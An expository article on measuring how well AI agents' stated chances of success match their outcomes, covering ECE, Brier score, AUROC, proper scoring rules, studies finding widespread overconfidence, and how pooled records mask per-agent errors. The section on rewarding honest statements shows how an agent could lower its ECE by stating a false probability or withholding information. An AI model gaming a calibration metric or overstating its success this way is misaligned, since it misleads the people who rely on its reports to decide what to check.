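# Calibration of stated success probabilities in mixed populations of agents

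## What does it mean for an agent's stated chance of success to be right?

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. An AI system that gives itself an 80% chance of completing a job is forecasting its own work, and its forecasts are calibrated if it completes about 80% of the jobs on which it says 80%. People who delegate work to such systems use these forecasts to decide which results to check and which system to send a job to. They often read forecasts from many systems on one scale, even though the systems succeed at different rates. A scale that is right for the group on average can be wrong for every system in it.

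Most of the theory comes from weather forecasting, where people have issued and scored probabilities of rain for decades. It applies to AI systems almost unchanged, but the terms need more careful definition, because a "chance of success" depends on which agent attempts which task and on who decides whether the attempt worked.

### Agents, tasks and success

An agent here is a model together with its version, tools and instructions. Changing the tools can change the success rate, so the record of the old combination may not hold for the new one. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also treats the model and its surrounding software as one thing under test. In that guide, a task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at a task.

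An attempt succeeds if the grader accepts the result. The grader may be a program, a model or a person, and it should judge the state of the world after the attempt. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and failed the test as written.

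Such mistakes make agents look overconfident, because an agent that confidently solves a task is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a customer-service test in which an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks. The agents' calibration improved markedly when those tasks were removed.

Let Y be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The stated success probability, P, is the number from 0 to 1 that the agent gives for its chance of success, and the base rate is the share of tasks on which it succeeds. It also matters when the agent states P. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for P before, during and after the work. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to give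 P at every step, as an estimate of the chance of eventual success given everything in the attempt so far. A P of 0.4 at the start and 0.9 near the end can both be sound for the same attempt, because the later one is based on more information. A record that mixes early and late statements is therefore hard to interpret.

### The calibration condition

The crudest test compares the average statement with the base rate. Kaddour and colleagues found agents that succeeded only 22% of the time and predicted 77%, and nobody needs a finer instrument to see that those numbers are wrong. But an agent could pass this test by overstating its chances on some tasks and understating them on others. Calibration asks for a match at each stated value:

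E[Y | P = p] = p, for every p that the agent states.

The left side is the expected success rate among the tasks on which the agent says p. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) gives the same condition for forecasts with more than two possible outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow and sunshine.

Meteorologists made this comparison long before it had a settled name. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 forecasts of rain by the probability stated. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 0.20, and only half of those at 0.80 or above. The forecasts were clearly informative, but the forecaster needed to adjust the probability scale.

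Statisticians usually quote Philip Dawid's definition of calibration from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, rain follows 30% of their 30% forecasts, and likewise for other probabilities. The calibration curve plots observed frequency against stated probability, and for a well-calibrated forecaster it is the diagonal.

An advantage of this definition is that it doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on a given day. An earlier proposal had the forecaster find all the days that were identical in every relevant respect and use the frequency of rain among them. Dawid doubted that anyone could select such days, or that two forecasters would select the same ones. The definition has the same advantage for tasks, because we can check whether an agent's statements of 0.9 come true nine times in ten without knowing the "real" chance that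 it repairs a particular piece of software.

Calibration is a property of a set of statements, never of a single one. If an agent says 0.9 and fails, the failure doesn't contradict the statement, which put the chance of failure at one in ten. Only a statement of 0 or 1 can be contradicted by a single outcome. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a stated probability of 0.7. The error on any single attempt is 0.3 if it succeeds and 0.7 if it fails, yet ten attempts at 0.7 with seven successes are perfectly calibrated.

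Now consider an agent with a longer record. It states 0.9 on 50 tasks and succeeds on 35 of them, and it states 0.5 on 50 other tasks and succeeds on 25. Its calibration curve has one point on the diagonal, at 0.5, and one well below it, at 0.9, where the success rate is only 0.70. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If the agent had a 0.9 chance of success on each of those 50 tasks and the tasks were independent, the probability of 35 or fewer successes would be below one in ten thousand.

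That claim depends on the assumption of independence. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems on when a forecaster with consistent beliefs should expect to be calibrated. A forecaster who learns every earlier outcome before each new forecast should always expect it. One who gets no such feedback should expect it, on a set of interchangeable events, only if the forecaster believes the events are independent. For example, if an agent needs only a working database for each of 100 tasks, and all the tasks use the same database, which has an 80% chance of being up, then the agent is right to say 0.8 on each task, even though it will succeed on all 100 or on none.

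### Which tasks to count together

Whether a stated chance of success is right depends on the reference set, the set of tasks over which one counts, even when the statements and outcomes stay the same. With 35 successes in 50 tasks at a stated 0.9, the agent looks overconfident over the whole set. Suppose that 30 of those tasks were small bug fixes, of which it completed 27, and 20 were database migrations, of which it completed 8. Then 0.9 was exactly right for the bug fixes and too high by 0.5 for the migrations.

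A system can also look well calibrated when one group's overconfidence offsets another's underconfidence. The groups might be kinds of task, customers, or different agents. Lane describes a plot for revealing this problem, called the grouping diagram. Within each band of stated probabilities, it shows the success rates of two groups of cases, chosen so that the rates differ as much as possible.

The right reference set depends on what the reader will do with the stated chance, so someone who only ever assigns migrations should count migrations. Whatever the set, the decision to include a task must not depend on its outcome. Dawid allowed the checker to pick almost any test set of days, even as the forecasts went along, provided that the decision to include a day came before that day's outcome. Otherwise, one could keep only the dry days and "show" that every forecast of rain was wrong. With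 agents, this kind of selection is usually less obvious. For example, a log that holds only the tasks customers complained about is selected by outcome, even if nobody intended it.

Under that proviso, Dawid proved a theorem about any forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Such a forecaster must assign probability one to the average forecast and the observed frequency converging on any such test set that grows without limit. The theorem concerns only the forecaster's opinion of the forecaster. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure of rain on all odd-numbered days and of none on even-numbered days. That person's beliefs are perfectly consistent, but some of the forecasts will be wrong within a week. Likewise, an agent's claim to be well calibrated is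 no evidence that it is, and the evidence has to come from outcomes.

Some reference sets also expose faults much better than others. Suppose a forecaster states roughly the success rate so far before each new trial. Dawid points out that this rule passes the ordinary calibration test on almost any sequence whose success rate approaches a limit. But if the test counts only trials immediately after a success, the rule fails whenever successes come in runs. An agent whose tools break for a day at a time would produce such runs.

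A stated chance of success is also ambiguous because an agent, unlike a weather forecaster, can try the same case again. Each task therefore has its own success rate over repeated attempts, perhaps 90% on one task and 50% on another, in Anthropic's illustration. In the earlier example, the agent says 0.5 on 50 tasks and succeeds on 25. It might succeed on half of its attempts at every task, or it might always complete 25 of the tasks and never complete the other 25. With one attempt per task, both cases give the same record, and 0.5 is calibrated in both.

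The difference is large for someone deciding whether to retry after a failure, because a second attempt works half the time on a coin-flip task and never on an impossible one. The chance of three successes in a row is one in eight for every coin-flip task, whereas in the other case it is 100% for half of the tasks and zero for the rest.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines consistency as whether an agent gets the same outcome when it runs the same task several times, and treats this separately from whether its confidence matches its performance. A calibration check on single attempts cannot detect consistency. Rabanser and colleagues measured it by running each task five times and averaging (2r − 1)² over tasks, where r is the agent's success rate on one task. This value is 0 for a task where the agent succeeds half the time and 1 for a task where it always or never succeeds.

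### Telling easy tasks from hard ones

Suppose a second agent has the same 100 outcomes, 60 successes and 40 failures, but states 0.6 on every task. It is calibrated because it succeeds on 60% of the tasks where it states 0.6, but its estimates don't help anyone decide which results to check. Bröcker makes the same observation about weather. A forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day will always be reliable, the meteorologists' word for calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

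This agent lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks it succeeds at than to tasks it fails. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half.

The agent that says 0.9 or 0.5 has 60 successes and 40 failures, which make 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one success and one failure. The success had the higher stated probability in 35 × 25 = 875 pairs, and the failure had it in 25 × 15 = 375. The remaining 1,150 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (875 + 575) / 2,400, or about 0.60. For the agent that always says 0.6, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50, no better than guessing.

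Ties are easy to mishandle, and they are common where agents favour a few round numbers. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts a pair only if the success had a strictly higher stated chance than the failure. On this record it would give 0.36, which looks worse than guessing.

The AUROC also depends on which attempts are compared. Hathidara separates a pooled figure, which compares any success with any failure, from a between-task figure, which compares tasks by their average stated chance of success, and a within-task figure, which compares good and bad attempts at the same task. The agents in that work learned to recognise from their first step which tasks they would fail, but found it harder to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. A high pooled AUROC may therefore mean only that the agent can recognise hard tasks, which is valuable to whoever assigns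 the tasks but less useful to someone monitoring a single attempt.

The AUROC depends only on how the agent's stated probabilities rank, so it does not measure calibration. If the agent halved them all, to 0.45 and 0.25, its AUROC would still be 0.60.

### Measures of calibration and overall quality

The most common summary of the calibration curve is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the statements into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the mean stated probability and the observed success frequency, and averages the gaps with weights in proportion to the number of tasks:

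ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed frequency in bin b − mean stated probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in bin b and N the total. The agent with two stated values needs only two bins. The gap is 0.20 at 0.9 and zero at 0.5, each with half of the tasks, so the ECE is 0.10.

Real agents state many different values, so the choice of bins affects the ECE. Hathidara uses ten bins of equal width. Suppose an agent states 0.81 on some tasks and succeeds on 91% of them, and states 0.89 on an equal number of other tasks and succeeds on 79%. Both groups fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where the average stated chance and the overall success rate are both 0.85. The bin therefore adds nothing to the ECE, although both statements are off by 0.10.

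The Brier score, after the same Glenn Brier, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between statement and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. At 0.9 each success costs 0.01 and each failure 0.81; at 0.5 every task costs 0.25. The total for the 100 tasks is 12.5 + 12.5 = 25, and the score is 0.25. (Brier's own formula adds up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles every value.)

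By itself 0.25 is hard to read, because it mixes calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the prediction problem. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to take it apart:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each stated value and the success frequency at that value. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, so it is large when success rates differ widely across stated values. Uncertainty is base rate × (1 − base rate), which depends only on the outcomes. For the agent in the example, the calibration term is half of 0.20², or 0.02. The frequencies 0.70 and 0.50 are each 0.10 from the base rate of 0.60, so resolution is 0.01. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The calibration term minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.02 − 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25.

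Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, replaces Murphy's long derivation with a comparison of three forecasts for the same outcomes: the original statements, the same statements corrected to the observed frequencies, and the base rate stated every time. The calibration term is how much the correction lowers the Brier score. Resolution is how much lower the corrected statements score than the base rate. If the agent said 0.7 wherever it now says 0.9, its Brier score would fall from 0.25 to 0.23, so its calibration term is 0.02. Stating the base rate of 0.6 every time scores 0.24, so the agent's resolution is 0.01.

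The table sets these forecasts side by side, with one more for contrast. Uncertainty is 0.24 throughout.

| Statements on the same 100 tasks | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 50 tasks, 0.5 on 50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 in place of each 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 on every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
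| 0.6 on each success, 0.5 on each failure | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The original agent can tell easier tasks from harder ones to some degree, but its Brier score is still worse than that of a constant forecast because its overconfidence hurts the score more than its discrimination helps. The last row shows the reverse case, an agent that separates successes from failures perfectly but states badly wrong probabilities. It has by far the worst ECE of the four and the best Brier score.

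That agent is also the easiest to correct, since anyone with its record could read 0.6 as "yes" and 0.5 as "no". The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general principle that a statistical correction can in principle always restore reliability but cannot improve resolution. If an agent always says 0.6, for example, changing that number to another won't show which tasks are hard.

The decomposition works poorly when an agent rarely states the same probability twice. If each of 100 tasks gets its own value, the observed frequency at each value is 0 or 1, so correcting the stated values to those frequencies appears to make them perfect, and resolution reaches its maximum for any agent. Binning avoids this, but as Siegert explains, the terms then add up to the score of the bin averages, which generally differs from the score of the stated probabilities.

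### Rewarding an honest statement

Brier worried in 1950 that forecasters would state whatever probability earned a good score instead of the one they believed. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score from stating a probability other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if they would always expect a worse score from doing so.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. Suppose the agent's own estimate of its chance is q and it states c. With probability q it succeeds and the penalty is (1 − c)²; otherwise the penalty is c². The expected penalty is

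q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)².

The agent's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when c = q and positive otherwise. An agent whose estimate is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it states 0.7 and 0.25 if it states 0.9.

The score loses this property if it uses the plain distance between statement and outcome instead of the squared distance. An agent that believes its chance is 0.7 then expects a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.0. Under this rule, an agent minimizes its expected penalty by stating 1.0 whenever it believes its chance is above one half. Hathidara tried both kinds of reward, among others, in training on recorded runs in a simulated web shop, and the agents' AUROCs were statistically indistinguishable. But AUROC depends only on the order of the statements, and an improper rule can distort their values without changing their order,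 so the result is not a reason to use an improper rule.

Other scores besides the Brier score are also proper. Bröcker showed that every strictly proper score splits into uncertainty, resolution and reliability, as Murphy had shown for the Brier score, and that a better-informed forecast has at least as much resolution. Under any such score, an agent can improve its score both by calibrating its stated probabilities better and by learning more about its tasks.

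The ECE gives no such incentive. In the table it is zero both for the agent that says 0.7 and 0.5 and for the one that says 0.6 throughout, so an agent that knew which tasks were harder could withhold that information without raising its ECE. A false statement can even lower the ECE. Suppose the agent that succeeded on 35 of 50 tasks at 0.9 receives 100 more tasks, so easy that it estimates its chance of success at 1.0, and succeeds on all of them. If it honestly says 1.0, the gap at 0.9 remains and the ECE over all 200 tasks is 0.05. If it says 0.9 instead, its record at 0.9 becomes 135 successes in 150, or 90%, and the ECE drops to zero. The Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.125 for the honest statements to 0.130 for the false ones.

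Dawid knew of this kind of cheating and thought it could work to a limited extent. It fails under a different choice of test set, because 0.9 is too low for the easy tasks alone and still just as much too high for the original 50.

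## How well do AI agents predict their own success?

Most AI agents overestimate their chances of success, often by tens of percentage points. They are also poor at predicting which tasks they will complete. Most of the evidence comes from coding, where success means passing a test suite, and much of it concerns models that their developers have since replaced. Overconfidence varies so much between models that a result for one is weak evidence about its successor.

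### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult changes to real software projects. The tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. Three models from around the end of 2025 attempted them. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 27% and Gemini 3 Pro completed 22%.

One agent did the work, and a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work started, the estimating agent could read the task and the code but could not run anything. During the work, it judged the steps taken so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change) without seeing any test results. A second version of this review added an instruction to look for bugs before giving the estimate.

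| Average stated chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| On the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| On the finished patch, after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

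Every average but one is too high. The exception is Claude three quarters of the way through, when it was 10 points too pessimistic.

The agents' estimates fell during the work about as much on tasks that ended in success as on tasks that ended in failure, so the decline is weak evidence that the agents were noticing trouble. The average estimates for the two groups of tasks stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on the failures. The agents' doubts largely disappeared once there was a finished patch to look at.

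In one example, the task was to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. After seeing a tidy, plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

The constant forecast from the previous section would have had Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' own scores on the finished patches were worse, at 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. Looking for bugs improved them to 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, still worse than the constant forecast in every case. But making the constant forecast requires the success rate, which an agent facing a new kind of task doesn't know.

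### Lower numbers or better information

A review that starts by looking for bugs could improve calibration in two ways. It could lower every estimate by about the same amount, which helps any overconfident agent but doesn't help identify the bad patches. Or it could lower the estimates more on patches that fail, which would help identify them. There is at least one clear example of the second, a one-line fix in a library catalogue that failed. An ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finding review found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave it 25%.

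Across all the tasks, though, there is little evidence that the bug-finding prompt added new information. It lowered GPT's estimates by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, which is nearly the same amount. It lowered Gemini's by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Larger drops on failures would be expected if the prompt helped tell them from successes, but neither model's difference is statistically significant. The more careful review also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 a task against $0.23.

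Small numbers also make every AUROC in this experiment uncertain. In all three models the estimate before the work had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review of the finished patch (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude). This is weak evidence for the surprising conclusion that agents judge a task better before seeing the solution, because each model had only 22 to 35 successes to compare with its failures and the 95% intervals are very wide. GPT's interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. All but one of the intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report include 0.5, so most of these estimates are consistent with pure guessing.

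If GPT's numbers only need to come down, simple arithmetic can do that more cheaply than a second review. Kaddour and colleagues tried Platt scaling, a common recalibration map, which is a function fitted on past outcomes that turns a stated probability into a corrected one. In its usual form the corrected probability is

1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b)),

where s is the agent's statement and one chooses the constants a and b to fit the recorded successes and failures. This brought the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews down from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 of the bug-finding prompt.

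The ECE of 0.01 is almost certainly lower than the recalibration map would achieve on new tasks. A fair test needs tasks with known outcomes that were not used to build the agent or fit the map, and Kaddour and colleagues mention no such held-out set. Such a low ECE also suggests that they fitted and scored the map on the same 100 tasks. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 new tasks a 35% chance of success. By luck alone, the observed success rate will typically differ from 35% by about four points, so the forecaster's ECE will be around 0.04, and higher if its stated probabilities fall into several bins. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore need some luck to get an ECE of 0.01 on new tasks.

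The comparison still supports the narrower point they used it to make, that the bug-finding prompt helped GPT no more than lowering its numbers would. Platt scaling doesn't add information either. GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58 as long as a is positive, and because its estimates separate successes from failures so poorly, the corrected agent would give a probability close to 35% on nearly every task.

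Asking several models before the work began did not fix the overconfidence. All three predicted the same result on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Models favouring their own work does not explain the overconfidence either. In a small comparison on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, with averages of 91% and 72%.

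### Estimates after every step

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran a larger experiment that gives a firmer answer on whether models can tell easy tasks from hard ones. They used the 1,140 short Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed each model a task, asked for the chance that it would solve it in one attempt, and had it write the code in a separate run. The prompt warned that promising a solution and then failing would be a very serious mistake. They also turned off the models' hidden reasoning to keep them from solving the task before making a prediction.

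The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. All of them overestimated their success rates despite the warning. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, which means they tended to give higher probabilities to tasks they went on to solve than to tasks they failed. More capable models didn't generally discriminate better between the two. The Claude family was the only one in which overconfidence shrank and discrimination tended to improve as the models became more capable, and most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

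Another of their experiments tested agents on longer work, using 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Each agent estimated its own chance of success after every tool call, up to a limit of 70 calls, and once more after submitting its solution. They told the agents in the prompt that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than solving the task. All five OpenAI models and all five Claude models were overconfident.

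The models' predictions mostly didn't improve as they worked through the task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discrimination was significantly better after submission than at the first step. During the task, the Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would eventually solve, which improved their AUROC at first. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail as well, and their AUROC fell below where it had started. For several of them, it recovered when the prompt asked them to reflect on what they had submitted. Barkan and colleagues expected models with extended reasoning to do better, but these models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. In a further experiment with paid contracts, models remained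 overconfident even when given a record of recent failures.

Sonnet's confidence rose during the work, whereas confidence fell in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to evaluate the work so far, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. The models were also different, and the SWE-bench Pro tasks were harder. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters, but an agent in the middle of its own work and an agent observing that work may need different corrections, even if they run on the same model.

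### Newer models

Developers have made progress on calibration since then. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. τ-bench simulates an airline service desk, and the study used only the 26 tasks left after the wrongly graded ones were removed. The agents stated their confidence after finishing, when they could see the full record of their work.

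On GAIA, newer models were clearly better calibrated than older ones, especially Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, was the only model that consistently underestimated its chance of success. On τ-bench, all the agents were severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed some improvement. Wrong answer keys can hardly explain the overconfidence that remained on these tasks. However, 26 tasks is a small sample for comparing models, and running each task five times isn't equivalent to testing 130 independent tasks.

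Discrimination improved much less. On GAIA it barely changed over the two years and got worse in some of the most recent models. On τ-bench it generally improved, but from a very low level. For most of the 15 models, discarding the attempts with the lowest stated confidence raised the success rate no more than discarding attempts at random.

Agents' success rates have been rising, which can improve calibration without improving discrimination. An agent that always states a 90% chance of success is overconfident by 40 points if it succeeds on half its tasks, and becomes perfectly calibrated once it succeeds on 90% of them, even though its estimates still don't distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Developers may also have trained models to state lower probabilities, which can reduce overconfidence but doesn't improve discrimination either.

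King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, found the same problem in estimates that didn't come from the agent's own statements. One method they compared uses the probability that a second language model assigns to the agent's last action. Its estimates appeared well calibrated, but their ability to distinguish successes from failures was close to chance.

Models do better on short questions with fixed answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions about physical situations, precise arithmetic, exact words in famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. The models ranged from Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which shared the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and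 one minute per question scored about the same, 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare these scores with 0.1875, which is what one expects from guessing among four options and always stating 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. This is a harsh test, because a model that gets 60% of the questions right faces more uncertainty than a guesser who gets 25% right. Against a constant forecast of the model's own accuracy, only Flash-Lite does clearly worse (0.367 against 0.25), while Opus 4.6 is far ahead (0.103 against 0.18). By the same yardstick, the coding agents of Kaddour and colleagues all lost. Good calibration on quiz questions is therefore little reassurance about long tasks, where the model has to predict a whole chain of its own actions.

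### Search tools and code tools

An agent's tools also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model: one without tools, one prompted on how to use tools, and one further trained to use them. The comparison covered only the questions that all three versions got wrong, to show how tools affect unjustified confidence.

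Web search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. Its average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 with search and training on NQ, a set of factual questions, and from 0.86 to 0.97 on HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining facts. A tool for running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.97 to 0.87.

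Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes or prints an error message, so the agent learns that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, and the agent may treat merely finding text on the subject as support for its answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the question type, because the model used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics.

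Confidence on wrong answers isn't a measure of calibration. Search raised the model's accuracy on NQ from 15.5% to 43.1%. If the model was about as confident on all questions as on the ones it got wrong, its overall overconfidence without tools was about 0.72. With search and training, its ECE was 0.53. So the gap between confidence and accuracy probably narrowed on NQ, even though the model was more confident in its remaining errors. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives about 0.67 without tools, and the ECE with them was 0.70, so the gap hardly changed.

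The trained agent was still very overconfident when it used the code tool. Its ECE was about 0.69 on the AIME questions, against 0.15 on MATH-500, an easier set of problems. These results come from a model with three billion parameters. Xuan and colleagues tested no model above seven billion and say they don't know whether the pattern holds for larger ones.

### How the error varies with model, task and moment

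Smaller models seem to predict their own success less accurately. In *Blind Spots* (2026), three open-weight models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chances of success before starting. GLM-5.2, the largest, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all three lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

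Models often adjust their estimates for difficulty, but not by enough. This implies overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on very easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found both in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of commercially available models.

A September 2026 test of newer models also fits the pattern. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six models read values off charts, which was easy for most of them. Fable 5 was right 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of 89%, and three other models also understated their accuracy. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence of 98% nearly matched its accuracy of 97%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated 98% but was right only 84% of the time. In another test, models had to find facts in a folder of financial documents, and adding irrelevant files lowered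 every tested model's accuracy by 4 to 18 points. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. However, the document test had only 41 questions, and several of its conclusions depend on how the answers are graded.

Success rates can differ much more between kinds of task than between good models. King and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 on the harder problems from three benchmarks. On software issues, the three models' success rates were within three points, at about 73%. On business workflows with many tools, they were 42%, 44% and 31%. An agent that said 73% everywhere would be calibrated on the software issues but overconfident by 29 to 42 points on the workflows. The Princeton team that studied 15 models also warns, in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, that scores from a single benchmark can mislead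 because an agent that is reliable on one type of task may struggle on another.

How well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success also depends on when it is asked. *Last Step Matters* (2026) followed agents through long research tasks, in which they often give up one line of search and start another. Their stated confidence predicted success much better after the last such change of direction. The best moment to ask may be hard to recognise, because nobody watching an agent at work can be sure that a change of direction is the last one.

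Claude Opus 4.5's calibration error varied widely across these experiments. Its estimates were well calibrated on GAIA. On SWE-bench Pro, its average estimate was 37 percentage points too high before it started work, 10 points too low three quarters of the way through, and 34 points too high for the finished patch. Subtracting 34 points from all its estimates would correct the average for finished patches, but it would make the GAIA estimates too low and push the average three quarters of the way through a coding task below zero.

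## Why can a mixed population be calibrated on average when its agents are not?

When agents err in opposite directions, their errors can cancel in a combined record. Suppose agents A and B both state a 0.7 probability of success on every task, but A succeeds on 90% of its tasks and B on 50%. If each handles half of the tasks, 70% of all tasks succeed, which matches the stated probability even though 0.7 is 0.2 too low for A and 0.2 too high for B.

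This population has pooled calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match success frequencies across all the agents' records combined. It lacks per-agent calibration, which requires them to match within each agent's record. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) draws the same distinction for any forecaster and any groups of cases. It calls the weaker property average calibration and describes it as fairly easy to achieve.

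### From each agent to the pool

Let r_a(p) be agent a's success rate on the tasks where it states p, and let v_a(p) be agent a's share of all the statements of p. The pool's success rate at p is then a weighted average:

r(p) = Σ v_a(p) × r_a(p).

If every agent is calibrated, every r_a(p) equals p. The shares add up to 1, so r(p) also equals p, and the pool is calibrated however the agents divide the work.

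Agents A and B show that the converse is false. Subtracting p from both sides gives the reason:

r(p) − p = Σ v_a(p) × [r_a(p) − p].

The pool is calibrated at p whenever the agents' weighted errors add up to zero, even if no single error is zero. For A and B, this happens only when each takes half the tasks. If B takes 80% of the tasks, the pool's success rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, and the pool is overconfident by 12 points although neither agent has changed. If A takes 80%, the rate rises to 0.82 and the pool is underconfident by the same amount. The pooled record alone doesn't show whether the mix changed or the agents did.

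A pool of agents stays calibrated under every mix if and only if each agent is calibrated. Each agent must be calibrated because a mix can give all the work to any one of them.

Each agent's share in the formula is its share of the statements of p, which may differ from its share of the tasks. If A and B handle equally many tasks but B says 0.7 four times as often as A, the pool's success rate at 0.7 is again 58%.

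The same formula implies that the pool's absolute calibration error is at most the average of the agents' absolute errors, weighted by their shares of the tasks, because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. This also holds for the ECE if the bins are the same for the pool and every agent. So if the pooled ECE is 0.3, at least one agent has an ECE of 0.3 or more. But every agent can have large errors even when the pooled ECE is zero.

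The agents' errors cancel in the pooled average but still worsen the Brier score. With equal shares, A and B together score 0.21 by always saying 0.7. They would score 0.17 if A said 0.9 and B said 0.5. The difference of 0.04 is the calibration term in each agent's own record (0.2²), which is zero in the pooled record.

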